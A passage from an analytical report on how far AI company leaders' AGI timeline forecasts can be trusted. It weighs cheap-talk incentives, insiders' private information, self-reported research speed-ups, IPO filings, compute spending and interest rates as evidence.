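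Some of what AI leaders say does carry a penalty if it turns out to be false, however. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats lying without penalty and provable disclosure as two ends of a range, with most real statements in between. A vague remark on a podcast is close to the no-penalty end, while a dated forecast with a clear definition is further along because the speaker will lose something if it fails.

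### When investors and regulators hear the same sentence

An AI leader who speaks in public cannot tell investors that AGI is near and regulators that it is far away. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, give the example of a company that wants a good credit rating from bond raters and low wage demands from its union. In private, it would tell the raters that business is excellent and the union that business is poor, so neither should believe it. If both hear the same statement, the temptations to overstate and to understate may cancel out, which would make the statement credible.

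The table applies this to an AI company, with invented numbers for how much the company gains or loses by telling the truth instead of lying.

| Audience | If AGI is near | If AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Investors alone | +3 | −1 |
| Regulators alone | −1 | +3 |
| Both at once | +2 | +2 |

In private, the leader would always tell investors that AGI is near and regulators that it is far away. In public, the leader does better by telling the truth, whether AGI is near or far. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Besides opposite temptations, it requires that convincing investors be worth most when AGI is near, perhaps because the company then needs enormous sums quickly. Convincing regulators also has to be worth most when AGI is far away, perhaps because the company would otherwise operate under strict rules for many years. If the leader lost 5 instead of 1 by admitting to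 investors that AGI was distant, the total in the last column would be −2, and the leader would say "near" in public regardless of the truth.

A second audience can also make a speaker less honest than they would be in private, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. A leader might tell officials frankly that progress had slowed, because the company wanted sensible rules, but not say so where investors could hear. A confidential briefing would then be more informative than a speech. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, a laboratory experiment by Battaglini and Makarov, found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes how the speaker communicates with the first.

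The credibility of AI company leaders' early dates depends largely on whether officials respond to them with restrictions or with help. If officials respond with help, both audiences reward the same exaggeration, and neither gives the speaker a reason to be accurate. American policy in 2024 and 2025 often seemed to favour help. *Against racing to AGI* recounts that a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to build AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, and that the government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. A leader speaking in Washington in those years had little reason to fear that an early date would hurt their company. If governments become more willing to restrict AI, early dates should become more credible, because leaders will have more to lose by naming them.

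### Is it all marketing?

Legg's 2028 estimate is hard to reconcile with the view that leaders simply say whatever helps their companies. He published it in 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old and had nothing to sell. He did have an incentive to attract investors, but a date 17 years away would do little to persuade people who want their money back within ten.

People who have left the companies also expect AGI soon. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. He can still gain attention and influence by predicting early dates, but he was not trying to raise OpenAI's valuation.

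Leaders with similar incentives also name different dates. Fortune has contrasted Altman, who spoke of 2030 in 2025, with Amodei, who was then talking about 2026 or 2027. Briefly's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* reports that by early 2026, forecasts ranged from the end of that year to another decade, while Altman said that AGI had already gone "whooshing by". Less than two years before, the leaders' forecasts had been fairly similar. They needed investors, recruits and friendly officials throughout, so those needs alone cannot explain why their forecasts moved apart. Different definitions of AGI explain some of the difference.

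The leaders' incentives differ, though. Google DeepMind can rely on Google's advertising income, so Hassabis has less need to excite investors. For years he gave later dates than his rivals, which fits the marketing explanation well. But that explanation fits less well with his shortening his forecast three times in 2026, when Google still had its advertising income. Also, not all senior figures at companies that spend heavily on AI talk it up. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP in early 2025 that enlarging language models would not produce human-level AI.

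Many leaders, then, probably believe roughly what they say. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt the dates, because people who believe AGI is near are the most likely to found companies to build it. Suppose researchers' best guesses form a bell curve centred on 2050, with a standard deviation of ten years, and only the most optimistic 5% start AI companies. The average founder would then sincerely expect AGI in about 2029, even if 2050 was the right answer. The founders' agreement with each other would show only that optimists start AI companies. Former employees' forecasts have the same problem, since most of them joined because they were optimistic too.

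Selection explains why founders predict earlier dates than other people, but it cannot easily explain why the same founder's date changes. Hassabis was already the kind of person who starts an AGI company when he gave longer timelines. When he shortens his forecast, something else must have changed, whether the evidence, his incentives or the opinions of the people around him. A change in a leader's forecast can therefore be more informative than the date itself.

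A leader's incentive to predict early AGI makes the prediction weaker evidence, but it doesn't make it evidence against early AGI. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within three years, and then hears someone predict it. If the speaker is a leader who would certainly make that prediction if it were true, and would be 90% likely to make it even if it were false, the listener should move only to about 22%. If the speaker has nothing to gain, and would be just as certain to make a true prediction but only 30% likely to make a false one, the listener should move to about 45%.

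The listener should go below 20% only if leaders are more likely to predict early AGI when it is not coming than when it is. That could happen if companies with stalled research made the boldest claims to keep their investors, as Rogers and Stocken found with companies in financial distress. The bold claims of 2026 came from companies whose models were improving quickly, so they do not fit this pattern.

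## What do company leaders know that outsiders do not?

A leader who wants people to expect AGI early may still have useful private information. The table divides this information into four kinds. In the last row, AI R&D automation means the share of AI research and engineering that AI systems do without human help.

| Private information | What a leader can learn from it | How far ahead it lets a leader see (rough estimates) |
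|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | What customers will soon be able to do | A few months |
| Training experiments | Whether a new method works, and roughly how good a larger model will be | Six months to a year or more |
| Computing capacity on order | How large future training runs can be | One to three years |
| Measured AI R&D automation | Whether AI is speeding up AI research | Months if the speed-up stays small, years if it compounds |

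Training experiments can help a company predict how a larger model will perform. OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how well the finished GPT-4 would guess the next word in a text. But in 2023 it reported that some abilities were still hard to predict. A leader may therefore know that the next model will be better without knowing whether it will be able to run a research project.

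Leaders can see furthest ahead from the computing capacity their companies have on order, but this is also their least private information, since data centres are hard to hide and companies tell investors about their spending commitments. Orders also show only how much computing power a company will have, not what that power will achieve.

### How far ahead are the internal models?

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. In the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that staff could use a first early version from 24 February 2026. Outsiders learned of the model on 26 March, when Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft announcement and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing what it called "a step change". In April Anthropic gave selected organisations access. On 9 June, about three and a half months after staff first had access to Mythos Preview, it released Claude Fable 5, a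 model of the same class, to the general public.

For hacking, the gap lasted longer. Anthropic wrote in the June system card that Fable 5's safeguards pass hacking requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so customers got roughly that model's ability. Anthropic's leaders also had some warning before February, because early training results already suggested that the model was unusually strong. They were concerned enough to order a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use it widely.

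A lead of three and a half months is substantial at the current pace. Anthropic estimates that the length of task AI can reliably complete doubles about every four months, so tasks would become about 1.8 times as long over that lead. Outsiders can extend this trend themselves, but they cannot know whether the newest model is on it. Mythos Preview appeared to be above it. When Anthropic combined hundreds of test results into one index, its models' recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where it divided the earlier period from the recent one.

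Some internal models are never released to the public. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's disclosure, Model 2 is only about a month ahead on the general index. Its lead was larger on a test of finding the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, where it succeeded 62.8% of the time and Mythos 5 succeeded 50.3% of the time. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff.

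If companies keep models like this for their own use, outsiders who judge progress by public models will underestimate the ability that matters most for forecasting AGI.

Mathematics provides further cases, though with less precise dates. The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. The conjecture was Paul Erdős's 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. If GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September, was the first public model that could have done the same, the public was three to four months behind, plus however long OpenAI's staff had already been using the internal model. An internal Anthropic model also settled the invariant subspace problem, so Anthropic had a lead too, but we can't tell how long it was without a date for the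 model's first internal use.

A company may also get better results by spending more on computing. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours did about as much work as one agent running continuously for 100 years. Few customers could afford that, even with the same model. Leaders may therefore know what AI can do at a scale that nobody outside has tried, and some results that seem to come from a secret model may come from this extra spending.

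### Why the advantage should fade with distance

Company leaders' private information is mostly about the current state of AI. A forecast also depends on how fast AI will improve, which even they have to estimate. Uncertainty about that rate matters more in longer-range forecasts.

As an invented example, suppose outsiders' estimates of the best internal model are typically off by four months of progress, while insiders know exactly where it stands, and everyone's estimate of future progress is typically off by 30% of the time ahead. If the two errors are independent, an outsider's total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. The insiders' advantage therefore shrinks quickly as forecasts look further ahead.

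| Forecast | Insider's typical error | Outsider's typical error | Reduction from inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year ahead | 3.6 months | 5.4 months | 33% |
| 3 years ahead | 10.8 months | 11.5 months | 6% |
| 10 years ahead | 36 months | 36.2 months | Under 1% |

Most of the AGI forecasts that leaders made in 2026 were for one to five years ahead. On these numbers, inside knowledge would help noticeably with the shortest forecasts and very little with the longest ones.

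Ten-year forecasts depend much more on open questions about research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes a future in which progress stalls because more computing power and data cannot produce the judgement of a great researcher. Further progress would then require a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the basic design that all leading models share. Anthropic considers this unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving. But leaders can't rule out a stall by seeing that an unreleased model is better than the last one, because progress could look exactly the same until shortly before it stalled.

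The leaders' record only partly supports this argument. Shane Legg made his estimate of AGI by 2028 before DeepMind had any advanced models, so one of the most durable long-range forecasts owed little to inside knowledge. Dario Amodei's short-range prediction about code also fits the argument poorly, because it came true late even at his own company. Inside knowledge can make a short forecast more accurate, but only if the leader has the right figures and uses them carefully.

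### If AI speeds up AI research

The calculation above assumes that outsiders are wrong about the present by only a few months. Their error could be much larger if they misjudge how far AI has automated AI research. Because better AI would help build still better AI, a difference that looks small today could change the forecast by years.

Anthropic makes a version of this argument. It thinks most AI progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude already does well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, people could spend most of their time choosing them and direct far more work than before.

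Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has estimated how much one internal measurement could matter. If Mythos Preview really made Anthropic's technical staff as productive as if they did everything four times as fast, he would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four. That difference of about 32 months is far larger than the four months in the calculation. If outsiders' estimates of the present were typically off by 32 months, knowing the truth would reduce the error of a three-year forecast by 68% and that of a ten-year forecast by 25%.

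Most of Greenblatt's change would come from concluding that AI was already much closer to automating research than it had seemed, and very little would come from expecting faster progress. Internal measurements can therefore matter for longer forecasts even if better AI does little to speed up research.

This is a strong objection to the idea that inside knowledge helps only with the next year, but it works only if leaders know how much AI speeds up their staff and what that implies for progress. Even people who start from the same number disagree about the implications. Anthropic had observed a fourfold productivity gain and estimated that the gain would have to be about ten times as large to double overall progress. Greenblatt thinks that staff working a little over five times as fast would be enough, and that a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, would imply about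 eight times.

The disagreement is partly about how much staff who work faster can achieve without more computing power for experiments. Greenblatt uses an exponent of 0.55 to convert staff speed into progress, but considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. With these values, staff who work four times as fast would make overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. A leader who knew exactly how fast the staff worked would still have to guess where in that range the company's progress fell.

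### What companies disclose about automation

How much AI speeds up staff is hard to measure. Companies mostly ask employees, and Anthropic has published the results in its system cards. Staff reported a speed-up of 20 to 40% in 2025, according to the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By April 2026, technical staff put the gain from Mythos Preview at about four times on average, though answers varied widely. Anthropic judged that its overall progress was still less than twice as fast.

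Later disclosures were similar. In July Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its research was significantly faster than before but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By then the clearest tests no longer registered improvements because models already scored too well on them, so Anthropic has to rely more on personal judgement. The conclusion about Mythos Preview rested mainly on a qualitative assessment by the executive responsible for the company's safety policy, and Anthropic had less confidence in it than in the same conclusion about any earlier model.

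The rise from 20 to 40% to fourfold may be smaller than it looks, because "productivity" can mean several things. Redwood Research distinguishes these questions:

- How much faster would everyone have to work, without AI, to be as useful as they are now with it?
- How many times more staff would the company need, without AI, to be as productive?
- How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI?
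- What fraction of the work does AI do?

An engineer might truthfully say that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, but that AI makes them one and a half times as fast. The answers differ because AI makes some tasks so quick that engineers do many more of them, including tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. Without AI, a sensible engineer would have dropped half of last week's list.

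Anthropic's poll of 130 research staff tried to deal with this by asking about projects they would have worked on anyway. That makes the median answer of four more meaningful, but the staff still had to imagine a week without AI.

People outside Anthropic report smaller gains. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, who estimated that AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects they were influenced by its earlier findings on exaggerated productivity gains. If so, Anthropic's staff might also give lower estimates after thinking harder about the question.

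Other companies have published less of this kind. In December 2025, OpenAI described AI that improves itself as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share what they know, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). But a company that publishes detailed measurements may help its rivals or attract regulators. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats this as a collective action problem, since every company would rather the others went first. It also warns that outsiders who infer automation from indirect signs will be much less reliable.

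### Why a system card deserves more trust than an interview

Greenblatt trusts system cards more than interviews because more people check them. Redwood Research mentions an Anthropic employee who said at a conference that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, a claim Greenblatt considers straightforwardly false. Someone answering questions on stage has no time to look up the figure, and Greenblatt expects the errors to be worse when the speaker benefits from a high number.

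This trust extends only to claims that are specific and precise, and the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview was neither. The card did not include the question staff were asked. Anthropic wrote that it took the figure "seriously", which is vague, and Greenblatt complained that outsiders could not tell how much Anthropic itself believed the result.

Formal documents can also contain mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because it was small and its questions were too coarse. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic had shared the survey questions and its follow-up with participants, which allowed METR to check such details. Numbers given in interviews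 rarely get that kind of scrutiny.

### Do people with the same access agree?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that people in the same organisations who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. If private information clearly pointed to early AGI, people who had it should mostly agree.

Anthropic's staff disagree even about what its current models can do. In a survey of 18 of them, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that both counts would fall if it discussed the question with the participants, as had happened with the previous model. Greenblatt's impression is that employees who have thought carefully about the overall speed-up put it closer to 1.5x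 than to 4x.

The company's official forecast may not represent its staff either. Redwood Research points out that most employees need not share Anthropic's expectation of powerful AI by early 2027. Its leaders may not fully agree among themselves. Jack Clark, a co-founder, gave a more than 60% chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Greenblatt had read the official forecast as implying about a 50% chance of something at least as demanding by early 2027. If Clark meant a figure close to 60%, the two are hard to reconcile, because they leave little probability for the nearly two years in between. Clark probably either thought early 2027 less likely than Greenblatt's reading implies or had become more cautious since confirming the company's forecast in September 2025.

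Researchers who have left the companies disagree even more. Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner both left OpenAI in April 2024 and later called AGI around 2027 plausible. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left two months before them, said in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. All three had seen OpenAI's internal work at about the same time, so what they saw cannot by itself explain why their dates differ. The difference probably owes more to how hard they think the remaining problems are.

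Outside evaluators, who do not need to sell the models, have mostly supported Anthropic's conclusions about what its models could not yet do. METR agreed that the models covered by the February report posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. But METR relied on later evidence, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

Another outside group tested Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model found four of the five key insights, work that the testers estimated would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. It also misjudged the quality of its own ideas and drew overconfident conclusions, weaknesses similar to those Anthropic's staff had described. This agreement makes the company's account of its current models more credible, but it is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, which the evaluators were not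 testing.

A company's chief executive may not be among its best-informed people. A chief executive sees the whole company, including its computing plans and finances, but usually hears about an experiment from someone else. The researcher who ran the experiment is more likely to know that it worked only once, or only after a person suggested the method.

In the first weeks after Anthropic staff began using Mythos Preview, some of them claimed that the model had made major research contributions by itself. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. A leader interviewed in those weeks could have repeated the early claims in good faith.

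## Do the companies' filings and spending match what their leaders say?

A company's filings and spending can be better evidence of what its leaders believe than an interview, because a company that doubts its own forecast has a reason not to risk a lot of money on it. A company may have to compensate investors if it puts a misleading claim in a share prospectus, the document it must publish before selling shares to the public. If it orders computing power for demand that never comes, it loses the money. Filings and spending are weaker evidence when the company has other plausible reasons for them.

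### What American law punishes

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue the company if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, was misleading on a point that matters to investors. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. Investors who sue over a misleading interview usually have to prove that the speaker lied or was reckless.

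Since 1995 another law has protected listed companies' forecasts if the company labels them as forecasts and adds meaningful warnings. It does not cover initial public offerings. A company that named a date for AGI in its first prospectus could therefore face a lawsuit if AGI had not arrived by then, although a court might still dismiss the case if the company had given specific warnings alongside the forecast.

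Companies take less legal risk when they state opinions than when they state facts. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. If Anthropic wrote that it believed powerful AI would arrive in 2027 without disclosing that most of its own researchers had told it otherwise, investors might have a case.

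Courts also dismiss legal claims over vague optimism, which they call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. Altman's remark that AGI was "very close" might well count as puffery. A prediction of an internal AGI system by the end of 2026 is more specific and so legally riskier. The law therefore discourages the precise statements that listeners could learn most from.

Securities law also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, since investors sue over hidden risks but almost never over exaggerated ones. Risk warnings are compulsory, but they also protect companies from later lawsuits, as Wang (2026) noted in a Reuters report on SpaceX's filing. Warnings in a prospectus are therefore much weaker evidence than promises in one.

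Regulators also don't vouch for what a company writes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulatory body has ruled on its accuracy or adequacy. The registration had not yet taken effect when Anthropic (2026) announced the filing on 26 October, so the company could still change the text, and it did so twice in the next fifteen days.

### Anthropic's prospectus

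Anthropic's risk factors run to almost 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). A date for powerful AI does not seem to feature prominently in the filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists ten main takeaways from a close reading. They cover money, governance and the plan for AI that improves AI, but none is a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. The list would probably have included Anthropic's 2025 forecast if the company had repeated it to investors.

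The lack of a prominent date is only weak evidence that Anthropic has changed its mind, because its lawyers would probably advise against one whether or not the company still believed its forecast. Suppose the date would be left out 95% of the time if Anthropic still believed the forecast and every time if it did not. The likelihood ratio would be 0.95, and a reader who started out 50% confident that Anthropic still believed the forecast would drop only to about 49%.

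| Subject | Elsewhere | In the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| When powerful AI will arrive | "Will be built" by January 2029 (March 2025 submission); perhaps one to two years (Amodei, January 2026) | No date among Mowshowitz's main takeaways |
| AI that improves AI | More than a 60% chance that an AI fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 (Jack Clark) | A threshold for faster progress that Anthropic "may imminently meet" (2 November) and then had met (10 November) |
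| Human extinction | A 10 to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity (Amodei) | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |

Anthropic's S-1 stresses the risk of human extinction to investors but gives no probability. Amodei has publicly put it at roughly 10 to 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), so on this point his interviews are more informative than the filing.

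Anthropic is much more forthcoming about AI that improves AI. It told investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company's warning that a flaw in one model could pass into the next and worsen over successive versions.

Anthropic's wording on how fast this is happening became firmer with each version. In October it wrote that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, as IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports. That version also contained the "imminently" warning about its safety threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI improves. On 10 November Anthropic told investors it had determined that the threshold was met.

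That determination is partly a forecast. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." A day earlier, the company had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, because the system card is about a single model and the determination is about where the company's research is going.

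This is still better evidence than a remark on a podcast, because Anthropic made a specific claim in a document that investors may be able to sue over. The claim also brings obligations, since Anthropic's safety policy sets out how it will monitor and reduce the risks as it approaches this point. METR's central estimate from inside the company, a doubling in the pace of progress, also supports the claim. If progress stayed twice as fast, four years of work would take two.

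But warning that its AI may soon improve itself also makes a company look good, and sceptics regard a prospectus as partly an advertisement, as IT之家 notes. Faster research also doesn't show how much research remains, so a company could double its pace and still be ten years from powerful AI.

Anthropic also wrote that it does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. Clark's forecast can still be right if it is about what AI will be able to do, or what another company will allow. But Anthropic could keep people in its research after it no longer needs them, so waiting for it to remove them could mean missing when AI became able to do the work alone.

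The prospectus describes bleak consequences if progress slowed. Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. According to Mills, Anthropic has also promised suppliers minimum payments for computing regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Missing some payments could put it in default on other agreements. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, concludes that weaker demand would put great pressure on its margins. Nobody at Anthropic needs to stress these risks in an interview about the future of AI, but investors would have a strong case against the company if it had left them out of the prospectus.

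### SpaceX's prospectus

Elon Musk's xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, so SpaceX's prospectus covers it. Wang found that the company was far more cautious in the filing than Musk had been in public. SpaceX warned that its planned data centres in space rely on unproven technologies and may never be commercially viable, while Musk had been promoting them for weeks. This is a good reason to discount Musk's public statements about products, but it is weaker evidence about his forecast of superhuman AI by 2026, because a warning about data centres in space has little to do with what AI can do.

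SpaceX's accounts are more useful here. Its AI unit, which includes the social network X, took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about a third less than Twitter alone used to earn, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that SpaceX invested $7.72 billion in AI that quarter. That is more than nine times the unit's revenue and about three-quarters of everything SpaceX invested. Musk evidently believes in AI enough to spend heavily on it, but customers were not yet paying as if xAI were months away from AGI.

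Accounting rules could eventually test that belief. An investor group complained that SpaceX's IPO filing left out information about xAI, and raised the question of testing its assets for impairment (an unexpected fall in their value), according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. If SpaceX had to record a large impairment, it would be admitting that xAI's prospects were worse than it had thought, whatever Musk was saying at the time.

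Shareholders will have little power to punish the leaders of Anthropic or SpaceX for a bad forecast. Anthropic's founders will together control 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, and SpaceX told investors that Musk will be able to elect a majority of its board. The main remaining penalties are lawsuits and a fall in the share price.

### Spending as a forecast

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested roughly $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres and their chips. By February 2026 they planned to invest about $650 billion that year. Anthropic is much smaller, but Fortune reported that it disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments in its November filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, so the commitments equal roughly thirteen years of revenue at that rate. They are almost seven times the $131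 billion that Mowshowitz says the company has on hand.

RAND's review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, gives the case for treating such investment as an implicit forecast. Companies that risk this much money presumably expect AI to become far more valuable, and spending is harder to fake than enthusiasm. RAND also raises three objections.

The same firms make the investments and the public claims. If Amodei expects powerful AI soon, he will both say so and order computing power, so treating the order as separate confirmation counts one belief twice. Spending can show that a leader is sincere, but it is much weaker evidence that the leader is right, because an overconfident company will spend too much for the same reason that it forecasts too early.

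Fear of falling behind can also explain the spending. Suppose missing out on AGI would cost a company $2 trillion, and it can avoid this loss by investing $150 billion. The investment is worthwhile if the chance of AGI is above 7.5%. An outsider who sees the spending learns that the company puts the chance above 7.5%, but not whether it puts it at 10% or 90%.

RAND's remaining objection is that these firms have few comparable uses for the money. A company with huge profits from advertising or online shopping may have no better project, and would otherwise return the cash to shareholders. The objection applies less to SpaceX, which could have spent more on rockets and satellites. Its cash fell by $8.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it owed $29.1 billion. SpaceX's investment in AI is therefore a clearer sign of belief than the same sum would be from Google.

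Computing power is also valuable without AGI. For example, if Anthropic's commitments were spread evenly over seven years, they would cost about $128 billion a year, a little under twice its current annual rate of revenue. Its revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter, and at that pace it would pass $128 billion a year within two more quarters. The commitments therefore imply that Anthropic expects demand for AI to keep growing quickly, but they could be justified without AGI.

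Spending can also understate what a leader believes. In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company could go bankrupt if it bought computing power for the growth it expected and that growth came a year late. So even someone who thinks powerful AI is probably two years away would order less computing power than this belief seems to justify. Anthropic told investors that it had underestimated its computing needs in the past.

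### What the companies expect to earn

Revenue projections allow a more direct comparison, because a company that sells AGI should earn a great deal from it. In November 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic was projecting revenue of up to $70 billion in 2028. At the time, Anthropic officially forecast powerful AI by early 2027. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was projecting revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030, the year by which Altman expected AI to do things that people cannot.

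People around the world earn very roughly $60 trillion a year from their work. If AI did a tenth of that work at a tenth of the wage, its sellers would earn $600 billion a year. If it did half the work at a fifth of the wage, they would earn $6 trillion. OpenAI's projection is plausible in the first case, where AI is extremely useful but people still do most of the work. It looks very small compared with the second, which is closer to what AGI would mean if it had spread through the economy by 2030.

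A company could make a low projection and still expect AGI early. Competition could push prices down so far that customers, rather than AI companies, get most of the benefit. Chips could be scarce, or employers could be slow to reorganise. Companies also have reason to show investors a figure they can beat. But a leader who relies on any of these explanations has to accept that AGI could arrive without changing the economy very much for several years, and most leaders don't describe it that way to the public.

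Anthropic's revenue projection was far too low. By the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was running at about $68 billion a year, close to its most optimistic projection for 2028. Companies that listed through SPACs usually fell short of their projections, so an error in this direction is unusual. It suggests that a modest revenue projection is poor evidence against rapid progress, though the revenue came from models that still fall short of Anthropic's description of powerful AI.

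### What interest rates imply

Bond investors have no AI company to promote, and their opinions affect prices. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should be much higher if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon.

People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save for afterwards either. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer more. A standard approximation is:

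real interest rate ≈ impatience + *θ* × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction.

Here *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 0.5%, *θ* at 1, growth at 1.5% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 2%. If everyone expected growth of 10% a year instead, the real rate would be 10.5%.

Few people are certain whether AI will transform the world, so the size of the effect depends on how likely they think it is. Suppose a bond would be almost worthless to its owner if AI transformed the world well before the bond matured, because the owner would be either enormously rich or dead. A 50% chance of this would halve what the bond is worth today. If the probability is *p* and the bond lasts *T* years, the extra yearly interest is −ln(1 − *p*)/*T*.

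| Chance of transformation well before the bond matures | Extra interest on a ten-year bond | Extra interest on a thirty-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16.1 points | 5.4 points |

If the normal rate is 2%, investors who accepted the 50% chance that Redwood Research attributed to Anthropic would want almost 9% a year on a ten-year bond. At the end of 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid a little under 2%, and thirty-year ones about 2.6%, so investors were not pricing in anything like Anthropic's forecast. But the table also shows that they could have given transformative AI a 10% chance within thirty years without anyone being able to tell, because that would raise rates by 0.4 points, and many other things move rates that much.

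Government borrowing and central banks can move interest rates by much more than that. Ten-year inflation-protected bonds paid about 4% in early 2000, when hardly any investors were thinking about AGI. Companies that borrow to build data centres also push rates up, whether or not their plans succeed. So a rise in rates would not by itself show that investors had come to expect AGI.

The theory also assumes that people expect to share in the growth. If savers think AI will take their jobs and enrich a small group of owners, they may save more, which would lower rates. Uncertainty about the future can have the same effect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish partly address these objections with survey data from many countries, which show that long-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. But ordinary differences in growth between countries may not reliably show how savers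 would react to AGI.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at AI news more directly in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). They found that long-term American interest rates typically fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. On the theory above, this means the releases made investors expect slower growth or think both extreme wealth and extinction less likely. It could also mean that investors were worried about their jobs, an important factor that the theory leaves out.

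Investors may be wrong. An investor who thinks so can borrow now at low rates or bet that bond prices will fall. The bet pays off before AGI arrives if other investors change their minds in time. If they do so only once it is here, the winnings come too late to be much use, so even confident believers may not bet enough to move the price. Most bond investors also know no more about unreleased models than the public does. They have heard the leaders' forecasts and largely discounted them, but research on earnings forecasts suggests that investors sometimes discount good news too much.

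## What do forecasters outside the companies expect, and how good is their record?

Interest rates are only indirect evidence of what investors think about AI. Other outsiders give dates for AGI, and most of those dates are later than the company leaders'. These forecasters usually have no AI company to promote, but they can still be wrong, and enough of their predictions can now be checked to assess their accuracy.

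### The newest forecasts

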